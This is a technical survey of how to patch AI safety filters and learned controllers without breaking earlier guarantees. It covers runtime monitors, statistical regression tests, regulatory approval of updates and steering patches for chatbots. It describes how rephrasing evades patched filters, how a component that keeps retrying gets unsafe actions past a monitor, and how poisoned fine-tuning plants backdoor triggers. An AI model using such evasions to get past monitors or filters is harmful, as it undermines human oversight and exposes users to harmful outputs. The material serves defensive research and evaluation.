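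A small radius protects old behaviour, but an attacker could easily evade the repair by rephrasing the request. Rizwan and colleagues found that after 2,000 corrections to Llama-2-7b, GRACE preserved the answers to 99.7% of unrelated prompts but corrected only 0.2% of paraphrases. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reports a similar result on a newer Llama model, where GRACE corrected 5% of paraphrases.

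HoReN compares the directions of activations instead of the distances between them, and moves each query slightly towards similar stored keys before looking for a match. Fang and colleagues report that after 1,000 corrections, it corrected 93% of paraphrases and preserved 99% of unrelated answers. But they tested it on zsRE, a benchmark whose unrelated prompts share neither topic nor wording with the corrections. Rizwan and colleagues say this makes a high score relatively easy to get. A request filter, by contrast, has to separate harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic.

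Later corrections can also undo earlier ones, because GRACE resizes old regions when it adds new entries. Suppose the key for M is the request itself, with a radius of 0.1, and the owner then adds a correction to pass the benign request at (0.15, 0.65). GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, about 0.035. A variant of M at (0.1, 0.75), which the first patch caught, now gets through. If two neighbouring corrections have the same answer, GRACE instead enlarges the old region, which may then cover requests that nobody has checked. The guarantee compares the patched model with the original one, so it doesn't protect the previous patch.

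### Letting a simple part take over

The Simplex architecture protects a system from its learned component without storing individual mistakes. It has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers and updating them while a system runs, which makes it a method for patching.

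Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks its distance from a wall every tenth of a second, during which the robot can travel 0.2 metres. If the monitor hands control to the brakes whenever the wall is less than 1.2 metres away, the robot never hits it, whatever the learned controller does. The owner can therefore retrain that controller without losing the guarantee. But if a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and may hit the wall.

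Shielding applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either limits the agent to a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice. The method needs an abstraction, a simplified model that allows for everything the real environment might do. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) learns this model from data, but its safety theorem holds only if the learned model is an abstraction of the system. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that its shield is sound relative to an abstraction.

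In a draft paper, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when an owner can replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument. Over T steps, they prove that

probability of a violation ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ bounds the chance that the true state is ever outside the monitor's estimated range of possible states. Each ε bounds the chance that, at that step, the monitor allows an action that is unsafe for some state in that range. The last term, η, bounds the chance that the design-time safety argument, including the one for the backup, is wrong. The classic Simplex guarantee is the special case in which the monitor receives the exact state and follows a fixed rule, so only η remains.

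The bound stays the same if the owner replaces the learned part while the system is running, even with a malicious one. A worse replacement only makes the backup take over more often. This holds only if the learned part cannot bypass the monitor. Skipping the check when the learned part reports high confidence, for example, would break the guarantee.

The monitor must also rule out the whole set of unsafe actions that the learned part might propose. Suppose it tests each action separately and admits 5% of unsafe ones. If the learned part keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, and the errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is 40% within ten tries and 92% within fifty. False alarms from added rules accumulate in the same way.

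Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every monitor. If two situations look identical to the sensors and an action is safe in only one of them, the chance of wrongly admitting it in the unsafe situation and the chance of wrongly refusing it in the safe one must total at least 1. A monitor that admits the action at most 1% of the time when it is unsafe must therefore refuse it at least 99% of the time when it is safe. The same limit applies to a request filter when a researcher and an attacker send identical text and the filter has no other information about them.

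In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied Simplex to path-following mobile robots with a learned controller trained to imitate examples. The architecture kept the robot safe even when the researchers injected faults. The learned controller can act freely only within the region from which the backup can provably recover. To enlarge that region, the researchers used several backup controllers and chose among them according to the circumstances.

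A second learned model is a poor substitute for a verified backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the idea to perception, warns that redundant learned components can fail together. A chatbot can safely refuse a request, but deciding when to refuse still requires recognising harmful requests, which was the original problem.

### When the outputs stay the same but the system changes

The proof for an added rule covers the filter's answers, but other parts of the system also react to the timing, number and meaning of those answers.

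A patch can preserve all of a filter's earlier outputs and still change what the system does, most simply by adding delay. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a model with GRACE took 1.32 times as long to run. Suppose a system waits 100 milliseconds for its filter and then lets the request through. If the old filter takes 80 milliseconds and a patch slows it by the same factor, the answer arrives after about 106 milliseconds. The filter still flags every request it used to flag, but the system no longer stops any of them. An owner could avoid this by blocking requests when the filter is late, but the system would then block more harmless requests.

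More alarms can also overwhelm the people who handle them. Suppose a filter flags 500 exchanges a day and staff can review 1,000. If added rules flag another 50,000, staff can review only about 2% of the flags, and most of the harmful requests they used to see may go unread. Staff who find that nearly every alarm is false may also start to dismiss the real ones. Christensen and colleagues note that the current collision-avoidance system for aircraft, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

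Other models may depend on the old outputs too. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that improving one model can make a downstream model worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream one. This happened in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. One cause is that the improved model may start to duplicate another source of information.

Adding a rule to a filter can remove information that another model uses. Suppose a third model selects accounts to suspend, using flags from the filter and from a separate keyword detector. The owner then adds the detector's keywords to the filter as a new rule. The filter now flags every request that the detector flags, so for those requests the third model's inputs no longer show whether the old filter would have flagged them. Retraining the third model cannot recover that information, but the owner can keep it by passing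 on the old filter's output separately.

In a control loop, a patch can also change which inputs the component receives. If a stored correction replaces one VCAS advisory, a different network may run a second later, and the aircraft may be in a different place. Each original network still produces the same output for every input, but the aircraft can now reach situations in which that output is wrong.

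## Bounding how often a patch does harm

An owner who can't prove that a patch preserves every old answer may still be able to bound how often it does harm. The owner would then claim, with 95% confidence, that the patch causes negative flips on at most a fraction p of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. To support this claim for a network of any size or design, the owner runs the old and new versions on a random sample from that distribution and compares their answers.

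### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a patch flips a fraction p of inputs from right to wrong. The chance that n independent inputs contain no flip is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If a patch's true flip rate is p, the probability of seeing no flips in n inputs falls to 5% when pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. An owner who sees no flips can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/n.

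| Rate to rule out | Clean samples for 95% confidence | Clean samples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A single flip in the sample raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and five flips raise it to about 10.5/n.

People have to judge only the inputs on which the two versions disagree, because a negative flip can happen only there. A test on 3 million requests might require only a few hundred human judgements.

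The 95% confidence level means that if a patch's true rate of harm is above the limit, the test approves it at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that an approved patch is within the limit. If nearly all of an owner's patches are above the limit, most of the ones she approves could be too.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the sample size. Anthropic's request filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its live trial, so a patch could lose a fifth of those flags while changing only 1 answer in 10,000. Sampling from the exchanges that the old filter flagged would be better. If the patched filter also flags all 30,000 exchanges in such a sample, it probably loses at most 1 flag in 10,000. At the trial's rate, though, the old filter would have to screen about 60 million exchanges to collect that sample.

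### When the measured error is not zero

For average losses in general, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If every loss lies between a and b, then with confidence 1 − β,

true average ≤ measured average + (b − a)·√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

For a loss between 0 and 1, a sample of N = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the correction is √(4.605/20,000), or about 0.015. To promise 90% accuracy, the owner would have to measure at least 91.5% on that sample. Chebyshev's inequality needs only a limit on the variance, but its correction here could be as large as 0.05.

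Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds on rare failures. With no flips in 30,000 inputs, its 95% bound is about 0.7%, which is 70 times weaker than 3/n. Its margin has to be wide enough for a true average near one half, where samples vary most, and it doesn't narrow when the average is near zero.

Unequal class sizes also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the 10,000 examples are 1,000 hateful comments and 9,000 harmless ones, and the guarantee concerns balanced accuracy. The correction then rises from 0.015 to about 0.025, because the 1,000 hateful comments count for half of the score.

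### A region tuned on its own test data

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues need this correction for their locally invariant domains, the regions of weights in which every setting meets a limit on average loss. If the region is fixed, each example has one worst-case loss that no setting in the region can exceed. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of those worst-case losses, so one correction covers all of the region's infinitely many settings, including one that an attacker picks after seeing the sample.

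The program enlarges the region while the average on the stored examples stays within the limit, so the region depends on those examples rather than being fixed in advance. The paper's statistical argument covers one updated model and evaluation data held out from training. But its pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and then to find the region. The paper describes no further split or correction for the search, and the stated confidence does not follow without one.

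The error can be large. A filter might have a separate weight for each of 100,000 rare words, with each word appearing independently in one in 100,000 harmful requests. About 90% of the words will be missing from a sample of 10,000 harmful requests. Their weights don't affect any of the stored scores, so the search can widen their ranges without limit and the certificate will still show no errors. After adding 0.015, the owner would conclude that no setting in the region misses more than 1.5% of harmful requests. But the region includes settings with huge negative weights for all the missing words, and a filter with those settings would pass the roughly 60% of new harmful requests that contain at least one of them.

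If data are plentiful, the remedy is to use one sample to find the region and a fresh one to certify it. If the program saves K regions and the owner may later use any of them, ln(K/β) replaces ln(1/β) in the correction. In the digit experiments, the program saved a region every 20 steps for 200 steps, which gives ten regions. With 10,000 fresh examples and 99% confidence, the correction would be about 0.015 for one region, 0.019 for ten and 0.021 for 100.

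### Separating the choice from the test

Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019, build this separation into training. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and the largest chance of it she will tolerate. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". For a patch, the unacceptable behaviour could be a negative flip rate above 1 in 10,000. The owner would then either get a patch that passed the test or keep the old component.

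Other methods leave the network unchanged and choose a setting on top of it, such as a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the aim as controlling a chosen risk regardless of how good the original model is. *Learn then Test* (2021) does this by treating each possible setting as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose the owner has retrained a filter and is considering 20 thresholds. For each one, she tests the hypothesis that the new filter loses more than an acceptable share of the old flags, and she accepts the threshold only if she can reject that hypothesis. Running 20 tests raises the chance of wrongly accepting at least one threshold, so she runs each test at a twentieth of the total error allowance of 0.05. For a threshold with no lost flags, the bound is then ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n.

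She can keep the original 3/n bound by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the one that flags most, and stopping at the first failure. She can then accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. She needs a separate test for false alarms, because the thresholds that lose the fewest flags also block the most legitimate requests.

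Conformal risk control is a related method for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold increases. It bounds the average risk over repeated calibration samples, which is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that the chosen threshold keeps risk within the bound.

### Using one test set many times

All these bounds assume that the test data did not influence the patch. Owners easily break this assumption, because a good test set is expensive to replace and they naturally look at what went wrong when a patch fails a test.

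Suppose a patch flips the answer on 1% of all inputs, or about 300 in a test set of 30,000. The owner stores the right answer for each of the 300 and runs the test again. The test now shows no flips, so the formula bounds the flip rate at 1 in 10,000. If the stored answers apply only to exact matches, the true rate on new inputs is still about 1%.

Testing many candidate patches on the same inputs is a less direct form of reuse, but it also makes a pass less informative. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each of which flips the output on a different 1 in 10,000 inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of showing no flips on 30,000 test inputs, but the chance that at least one shows none is about 64%. An owner who releases the first patch to pass has therefore learned little from the test.

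A correction for the number of candidates works if she lists them all beforehand, or if someone else holds the test set and reports only "pass" or "fail". If she stops at the first pass, all her twentieth candidate can reflect of the test data is that the first 19 failed. Her plan is then equivalent to a list of 20 fixed in advance, and the bound is again about 6/n. Once she sees which inputs failed, this argument no longer holds.

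### Small losses that add up

Even with fresh data for every test, a series of patches that are each acceptable can make a component too weak overall. If each patch is allowed to lower the catch rate by one percentage point, a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests could catch only 85% after ten patches. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

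Negative flips accumulate in the same way. If the original component answered an input correctly and the tenth patched version gets it wrong, at least one of the ten patches flipped it. Ten patches that each flip at most 1 in 10,000 inputs can therefore flip up to 1 in 1,000 together. The chances of a misleading sample also add up. Ten separate claims at 95% confidence are guaranteed to hold together with only 50% confidence. Raising each to 99.5% restores the overall 95% but loosens the bound for a clean sample from 3/n to 5.3/n.

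Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how an automatic approval rule could prevent this. They simulated software that detects a condition and measured its quality by sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

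In one simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching which measure got worse each time. Each proposal was an acceptable update to the current model, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Approval rule | Models approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
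|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the first model | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved model | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing updates only with the first model looks almost as good here, but it doesn't protect later gains. In another simulation, proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Both measures finished at 74.9% when updates were compared only with the first model, and at 79.9% when they also had to match every approved model. Comparing only with the latest model did slightly better, at 80.1%, so doing that is dangerous mainly when proposals keep getting worse.

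The rule that compares a new model with every approved model also limits how many errors its tests can make over time. It starts with the oldest approved model and stops at the first failure. Each new series of tests uses up part of an error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the series is old enough. Otherwise, the allowance would eventually be too small to approve anything. In the simulations, the allowance was an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 time points.

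For a safety filter, the equivalent is to keep every released version and compare each patch with all of them. Storing old versions costs little. The comparison takes more runs, but most answers will be the same across versions and need no human judgement.

Feng and colleagues designed their rules for a stable population and found that they can fail when the relative quality of two models keeps changing. In one test, each proposal was worse than the current model on average but better at certain times. Average specificity was 68.7% with the rule and 71.1% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and notes that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Inputs to a filter under attack will rarely meet that condition. Feng and colleagues suggest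 a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Changes that sampling cannot find

No finite set of queries can show that a patch is harmless everywhere, because the patched component could give the old answer on every tested input and a different answer elsewhere. Random sampling is likely to detect a common change but unlikely to detect a very rare one.

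The two-feature filter illustrates both cases. The bad patch, with weights (0.6, 1.4), stops flagging about 7% of the square of possible requests. If the owner draws 100 requests uniformly at random from the square, they will almost certainly include one that the patch stops flagging. A different patch might stop flagging only the harmful request A and everything within 0.001 of it. This disc covers about 3 millionths of the square, so a test on 30,000 random requests would miss it 91% of the time.

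The owner might accept a fault that affects 3 requests in a million. But an attacker who finds request A can send it every time, and the attack will always succeed. The guarantee covers only requests drawn from the same distribution as the old traffic, and the attacker doesn't have to draw from it.

A bound on the flip rate weakens but remains useful when traffic changes mildly. If the flip rate was at most p on the old traffic, and no input becomes more than k times as common, the new flip rate is at most kp. With p at 1 in 10,000 and k at 10, that is at most 1 in 1,000. But for an attacker who only repeats one request that used to make up a billionth of traffic, k is a billion and the bound is useless.

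It helps to sample inputs that resemble real attacks, such as random rewordings of known ones. The resulting bound holds for the collection of rewordings sampled from, but does not cover new kinds of attack. Inspecting the patch can help more. An owner who knows that it only adds a rule for flagging requests can conclude without sampling that no existing flags will be lost.

The situation is worse if the person who made the patch is dishonest. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can alter a classifier so that no feasible amount of querying reveals the change.

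### What regulators accept

Medical regulators already have to decide whether to allow updates that nobody has written yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through predetermined change control plans. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one.

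The December 2024 edition, which the current one replaced, gives more detail on the evidence. FDA recommended a limited number of specific changes, each tied to its own performance test, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should generally come from different clinical sites. If an update fails its criteria, the plan no longer covers it, and the manufacturer would probably need a new application to release it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the current edition, adds that the agency looks for statistical plans and test sets that developers cannot access. The agency also looks for checks that a change does not worsen specifications it was not meant to affect, which amounts to testing a frame condition.

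One rule also offers some protection against bio-creep. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. They must compare it with the earlier device as it was before any changes made under a plan, so planned updates alone cannot lower the standard. However, once the agency clears an updated version in a later application, that version can become the standard.

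The guidance is not legally binding, and the verification it describes is testing, not formal proof. The agency requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence, and weighs benefits against risks. A certified region of weights could still be useful in a plan, since the 2024 edition suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the range of automatic updates.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. However, changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128*, the assessment must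 also have covered those changes.

This exception suits a model that adapts automatically better than one whose owner writes an unexpected patch after an attack. Such a patch would fall under the general rule, so the owner would have to decide whether it is a substantial modification. The article doesn't set a maximum rate of regressions or require a mathematical proof. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

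The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced another paragraph of Article 43. The Commission warns that the text on its website does not yet include the amendments. The law postpones the high-risk obligations, by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products according to an independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law also defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An aircraft's collision-avoidance network fits that definition, but Article 43 does not directly apply to the group of product laws that covers aviation.

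## Patching language-model guardrails

When someone finds a new way to get harmful answers from a chatbot, the owner can patch either the guardrail classifier or the chatbot itself. The classifier is a separate model that flags harmful prompts or answers. The chatbot learned in safety training to refuse harmful requests.

A developer can patch the classifier by training it further on the new attack, lowering its threshold or adding a rule. She can patch the chatbot by fine-tuning it on examples in which it refuses the attack, or by steering its activations while it writes, without changing its weights. The patch should stop the attack and its variants without letting through attacks that were blocked before or blocking legitimate requests. To prove that it does, she first has to define which texts count as variants.

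### Why text has no small neighbourhood

A verifier can let every pixel in an image change by 1/255 of its range, and the image will almost certainly still show the same thing. Text is made of separate tokens, with no intermediate values between them, so it can't be changed by a similarly small amount.

Counting changed words doesn't show whether two requests have the same intention. "How do I stop my partner tracking my phone?" and "How do I start tracking my partner's phone?" share most of their words but have opposite intentions, while a French translation of either question changes nearly every word and keeps the intention. The set of texts within a few word changes of a request is also huge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, replacing any two tokens of a 20-token request gives about 2 trillion texts, most of them nonsense.

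A verifier can instead define a region around the network's internal representation of a text. But this region may exclude real rewordings of the text, as WARP's certified radii did, and may include points that no text produces.

### Regions of harm inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, draw their regions as late in the network as possible. Their classifiers have two parts. A transformer turns the text into a list of numbers x, called the last hidden state, and a final head computes

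σ(w·x + b).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and increases with its input. The classifier flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verify only the head.

They ran 10,000 harmful records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated hate-speech dataset, through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting hidden states. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, the lowest value of w·x + b inside it is

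b + Σ min(wᵢ·lᵢ, wᵢ·uᵢ).

If the head flags the point with this value, it flags the whole box. This corner calculation is exact and needs only one pass through the dimensions. The same calculation gave the two-feature filter's lowest score at (0.9, 0.3).

A box can fail this test even when the head flags every text used to draw it. With weights (1, 1) and bias −1, the head gives harmful requests at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) a score of 0.2 each. The axis-aligned box around them has a corner at (0.3, 0.3), which scores −0.4. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to fit the data. Here, the rotated box shrinks to the line segment between the two requests, where every score is 0.2. They also tried grouping the hidden states into clusters, each with its own box.

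Three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained for the test, each with two thresholds. The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between catching harmful records and avoiding false alarms on 200 test records. The cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful records among them. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. Every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample at both thresholds.

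Kezins and colleagues then replaced the boxes with a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the same hidden states. If x has a Gaussian distribution, so does w·x + b, and a standard formula gives the share that lies above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage.

| Classifier | Thresholds (balanced, cautious) | Harmful test records caught at balanced threshold | Certified coverage (balanced, cautious) | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful records |
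|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48, 0.13 | 86% | 55%, 100% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37, 0.15 | 85% | 90%, 98% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80, 0.80 | 100% | 80%, 80% | 0.003 |

### What the failed proofs mean

The single boxes were bound to fail because each one encloses all 10,000 records, and every classifier scored at least one of those records far below both thresholds. Running the classifiers on the records is enough to find these mistakes and the texts that cause them.

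Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the counterexamples are not just artefacts of the boxes' shape. They are right about the single boxes, but the claim is less certain for the clustered ones, because the clustering method can leave isolated records out of every cluster, and the missed records may be among those left out.

A counterexample here is a point in the space of hidden states, and Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible to turn such a point back into a prompt. There may be no text that produces it, so a failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists. A successful proof would be more informative, because it would cover every text whose hidden state falls in the box.

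Many harmful texts would still fall outside the boxes. Kezins and colleagues drew the boxes from 9,900 records and tested them on 100 others. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the new harmful records, and clustering raised this to at most 28%. They attribute the low figure to the wide spread of Llama's representations of harm.

The number of dimensions probably matters too. In any single dimension, a new record has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so if they were independent, a new record would fall outside the box in at least one of them 56% of the time.

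The coverage figures describe the fitted distributions and are not lower bounds on what the classifiers catch. For GPT-2, the certified coverage of 90% is higher than the 85% measured on test records, although a sample of 100 could easily be off by that much. For BERT and Llama, certified coverage is much lower than the measured rate, which suggests that the distributions fit poorly. BERT's 100% coverage at the cautious threshold is especially misleading, because BERT gave one of the records behind that figure a score of 0.070, well below the threshold of 0.13, and an attacker could send that record.

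The method is more promising for checking a patch that changes only the head. The owner can repeat the calculation on every stored box almost instantly. She can also compare the heads directly, because the new score minus the old one is another weighted sum. If the lowest value of this difference in a box is at least 0 and the threshold stays the same, the new head flags everything in that box that the old one flagged.

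### When the layers beneath the head change

Most fine-tuning changes the transformer as well as the head. Kezins and colleagues trained their classifiers this way, updating all the weights of BERT and GPT-2 and adding small trainable modules throughout Llama. If an owner patches a classifier this way, its old certificate no longer covers the same texts.

Suppose a transformer computes the two features of the example filter, and the owner has proved that the filter flags everything with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.3. A patch to the transformer then moves the harmful request A from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.15). The head hasn't changed and the proof about it is still correct, but A now scores −0.05 and gets through.

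Updating a chatbot can change how its guardrail behaves even if nobody changes the classifier. Anthropic's linear probe, for example, reads the chatbot's activations, so an update to the chatbot changes the probe's input. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that systems with such classifiers typically assume that embeddings stay stable across model updates. It models possible changes in the embeddings as random noise, a shift in one direction, or a transformation such as a rotation.

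A rotation preserves the distances between all texts but can change their scores, because the head's weights still apply to the old directions. Swapping the filter's two features also preserves distances, but with weights (1, 1.3) it lowers the score of the harmful request M from 0.01 to −0.17.

A guarantee would be possible if a patch moved no text's hidden state x by more than a fixed distance r, because w·x + b would then change by at most r times the length of w. But proving such a limit for every text would require bounds on the whole transformer. Measuring a small change is not enough to show that behaviour is preserved, since *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports restoring a model's harmful capabilities with less change to its representations than harmless fine-tuning caused.

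The owner can instead run her stored harmful texts through the patched transformer, draw new boxes and verify those. This is quick, but the new boxes may not contain every text the old ones did. The hate-speech classifiers with certified weight regions avoided this problem by keeping the embeddings frozen.

### Steering a chatbot towards refusal

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested four forms of activation steering as patches. Let h be the activations at one layer and r a direction associated with refusing:

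- AST adds the same multiple of r to h for every prompt.
- CAST, or conditional activation steering, adds it only if the activations match a learned pattern of harmful prompts closely enough.
- AdaSteer calculates a separate strength for each prompt and adds a second direction to counteract refusals of harmless prompts.
- AlphaSteer adds λ·Δ·P·h, where P keeps only the directions that benign prompts hardly use, Δ turns what remains into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength.

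CAST satisfies a frame condition, meaning that if a prompt doesn't match the pattern, the chatbot computes exactly what it did before. But as with GRACE's stored corrections, nobody can list which texts will match.

AlphaSteer uses a matrix P to keep its steering from affecting benign prompts. Suppose a prompt's activation vector h has two coordinates, and the second is 0 for every benign prompt in the training set. P then sets the first coordinate to 0 and keeps the second. A benign prompt at (3, 0) gives P·h = 0, so the steering has no effect on it, while a harmful prompt at (1, 2) gives (0, 2) and triggers a refusal. But a new benign prompt at (3, 0.5) gives (0, 0.5), so it receives a quarter of the harmful prompt's steering. In a real model, even the benign training prompts have small components in the directions that P keeps, so the steering may affect them slightly too.

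### What PatchBench measured

To test patches on real failures, Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 prompts from public collections on eight open-weight models. They filtered and ranked the harmful answers automatically, checked the leading candidates by hand, and kept 50 failures for each model, 400 in all. Weapons account for 38.5% of these, cyber attacks for 36%, and crime, fraud and abuse for 25.5%. Most of the selected prompts were chosen for only one model.

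For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five are benign requests with the same structure, and five use the same alarming words in a harmless context. The patched model should refuse the original prompt and its harmful variants but answer the ten benign neighbours.

The table gives results for four of the models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of benign neighbours not refused.

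| Model | Unpatched | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1, 98.6 | 95.6, 66.8 | 82.5, 82.4 | 87.9, 84.4 | 92.5, 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2, 99.2 | 89.9, 63.2 | 67.5, 91.4 | 77.2, 96.0 | 73.2, 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2, 97.1 | 88.4, 47.8 | 81.5, 70.8 | 88.5, 65.3 | 87.7, 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2, 98.8 | 87.1, 28.4 | 58.5, 76.8 | 87.6, 86.7 | 65.8, 94.8 |

Surface similarity between prompts is a poor guide to how a model will respond to them. The unpatched models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, although each set was built around a prompt that the model had answered. In many cases, changing the wording or form of that prompt was enough to make the model refuse.

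Every patch made the models refuse more harmful prompts, but also more benign ones. The types of benign prompts refused varied. Most of the benign requests that AlphaSteer newly made Llama refuse had the same structure as the harmful ones, so AlphaSteer may have learned to react to the form of the request.

Canesse and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The next table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

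| Model | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | −20.81 | −3.44 | −2.50 | −4.88 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.62 | −1.16 | −11.85 | −10.29 |
| Llama 8B | −6.20 | −0.07 | −5.81 | −2.50 |
| Gemma 4B | −17.20 | −0.52 | −4.00 | −10.20 |

With CAST, Llama's MMLU score barely moved, but the share of benign neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points, so at least 26.3% of them were negative flips. An owner who checked only MMLU would have missed nearly all of this damage, probably because exam questions seldom match CAST's pattern of harmful prompts, while the benign neighbours often do.

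On Mistral, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer showed the reverse pattern, preserving about 96% of the benign neighbours but lowering the exam score by more than 10 points. The neighbour score counts any response that isn't a refusal, so it can stay high while the model's answers get worse.

No patch was best on every model and measure. On Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model, AlphaSteer refused the largest share of harmful prompts (79.7%) but answered the smallest share of benign neighbours (74.8%). AST, the most damaging patch on the smaller models, answered 94.5% of the benign neighbours on Llama-4-Scout but refused only 62.5% of the harmful prompts.

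These are test results, and some of the labels are wrong. WildGuard, the classifier used to label refusals, agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 responses and missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, so the true losses on benign prompts may be slightly larger. BEAVER could replace some of the tests with proved bounds, but only for one neighbour at a time.

### What Patcher's theorems cover

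An attacker can poison fine-tuning data so that a chatbot refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. If the owner trains the chatbot to refuse only the prompt that someone reported, the trigger will probably still work in other prompts.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, repair such a backdoor from a single reported prompt and answer:

1. They measure how strongly the probability of the reported answer depends on each token of the prompt. They split the tokens into a high group and a low group, and treat the high group as the trigger.
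2. They insert the suspected trigger into 150 harmful prompts. They pair these prompts, with and without the trigger, with a fixed refusal.
3. They fine-tune the model with three penalties. One is for failing to give the refusal. The other two are for changing the model's next-token probabilities on harmful prompts without the trigger and on benign prompts.

On a Llama model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, five kinds of attack succeeded 95% to 99% of the time before the patch and at most 1% afterwards. The patch lowered accuracy on the sentiment task by at most three percentage points. When Gao and colleagues removed the two penalties for change, accuracy fell to 49%, about the same as guessing between two labels.

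They also prove two bounds. The refusal bound says that, over the harmful examples used for patching,

average probability of the fixed refusal ≥ e^(−ε₁),

where ε₁ is a limit on the average refusal penalty. The preservation bound says that, over the examples used to limit change,

average change in next-token probabilities ≤ √(ε₂/(2m)).

Here ε₂ is the upper limit on the average penalty for change per answer, and m is the length of the shortest answer in tokens. The change at each token is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of next tokens.

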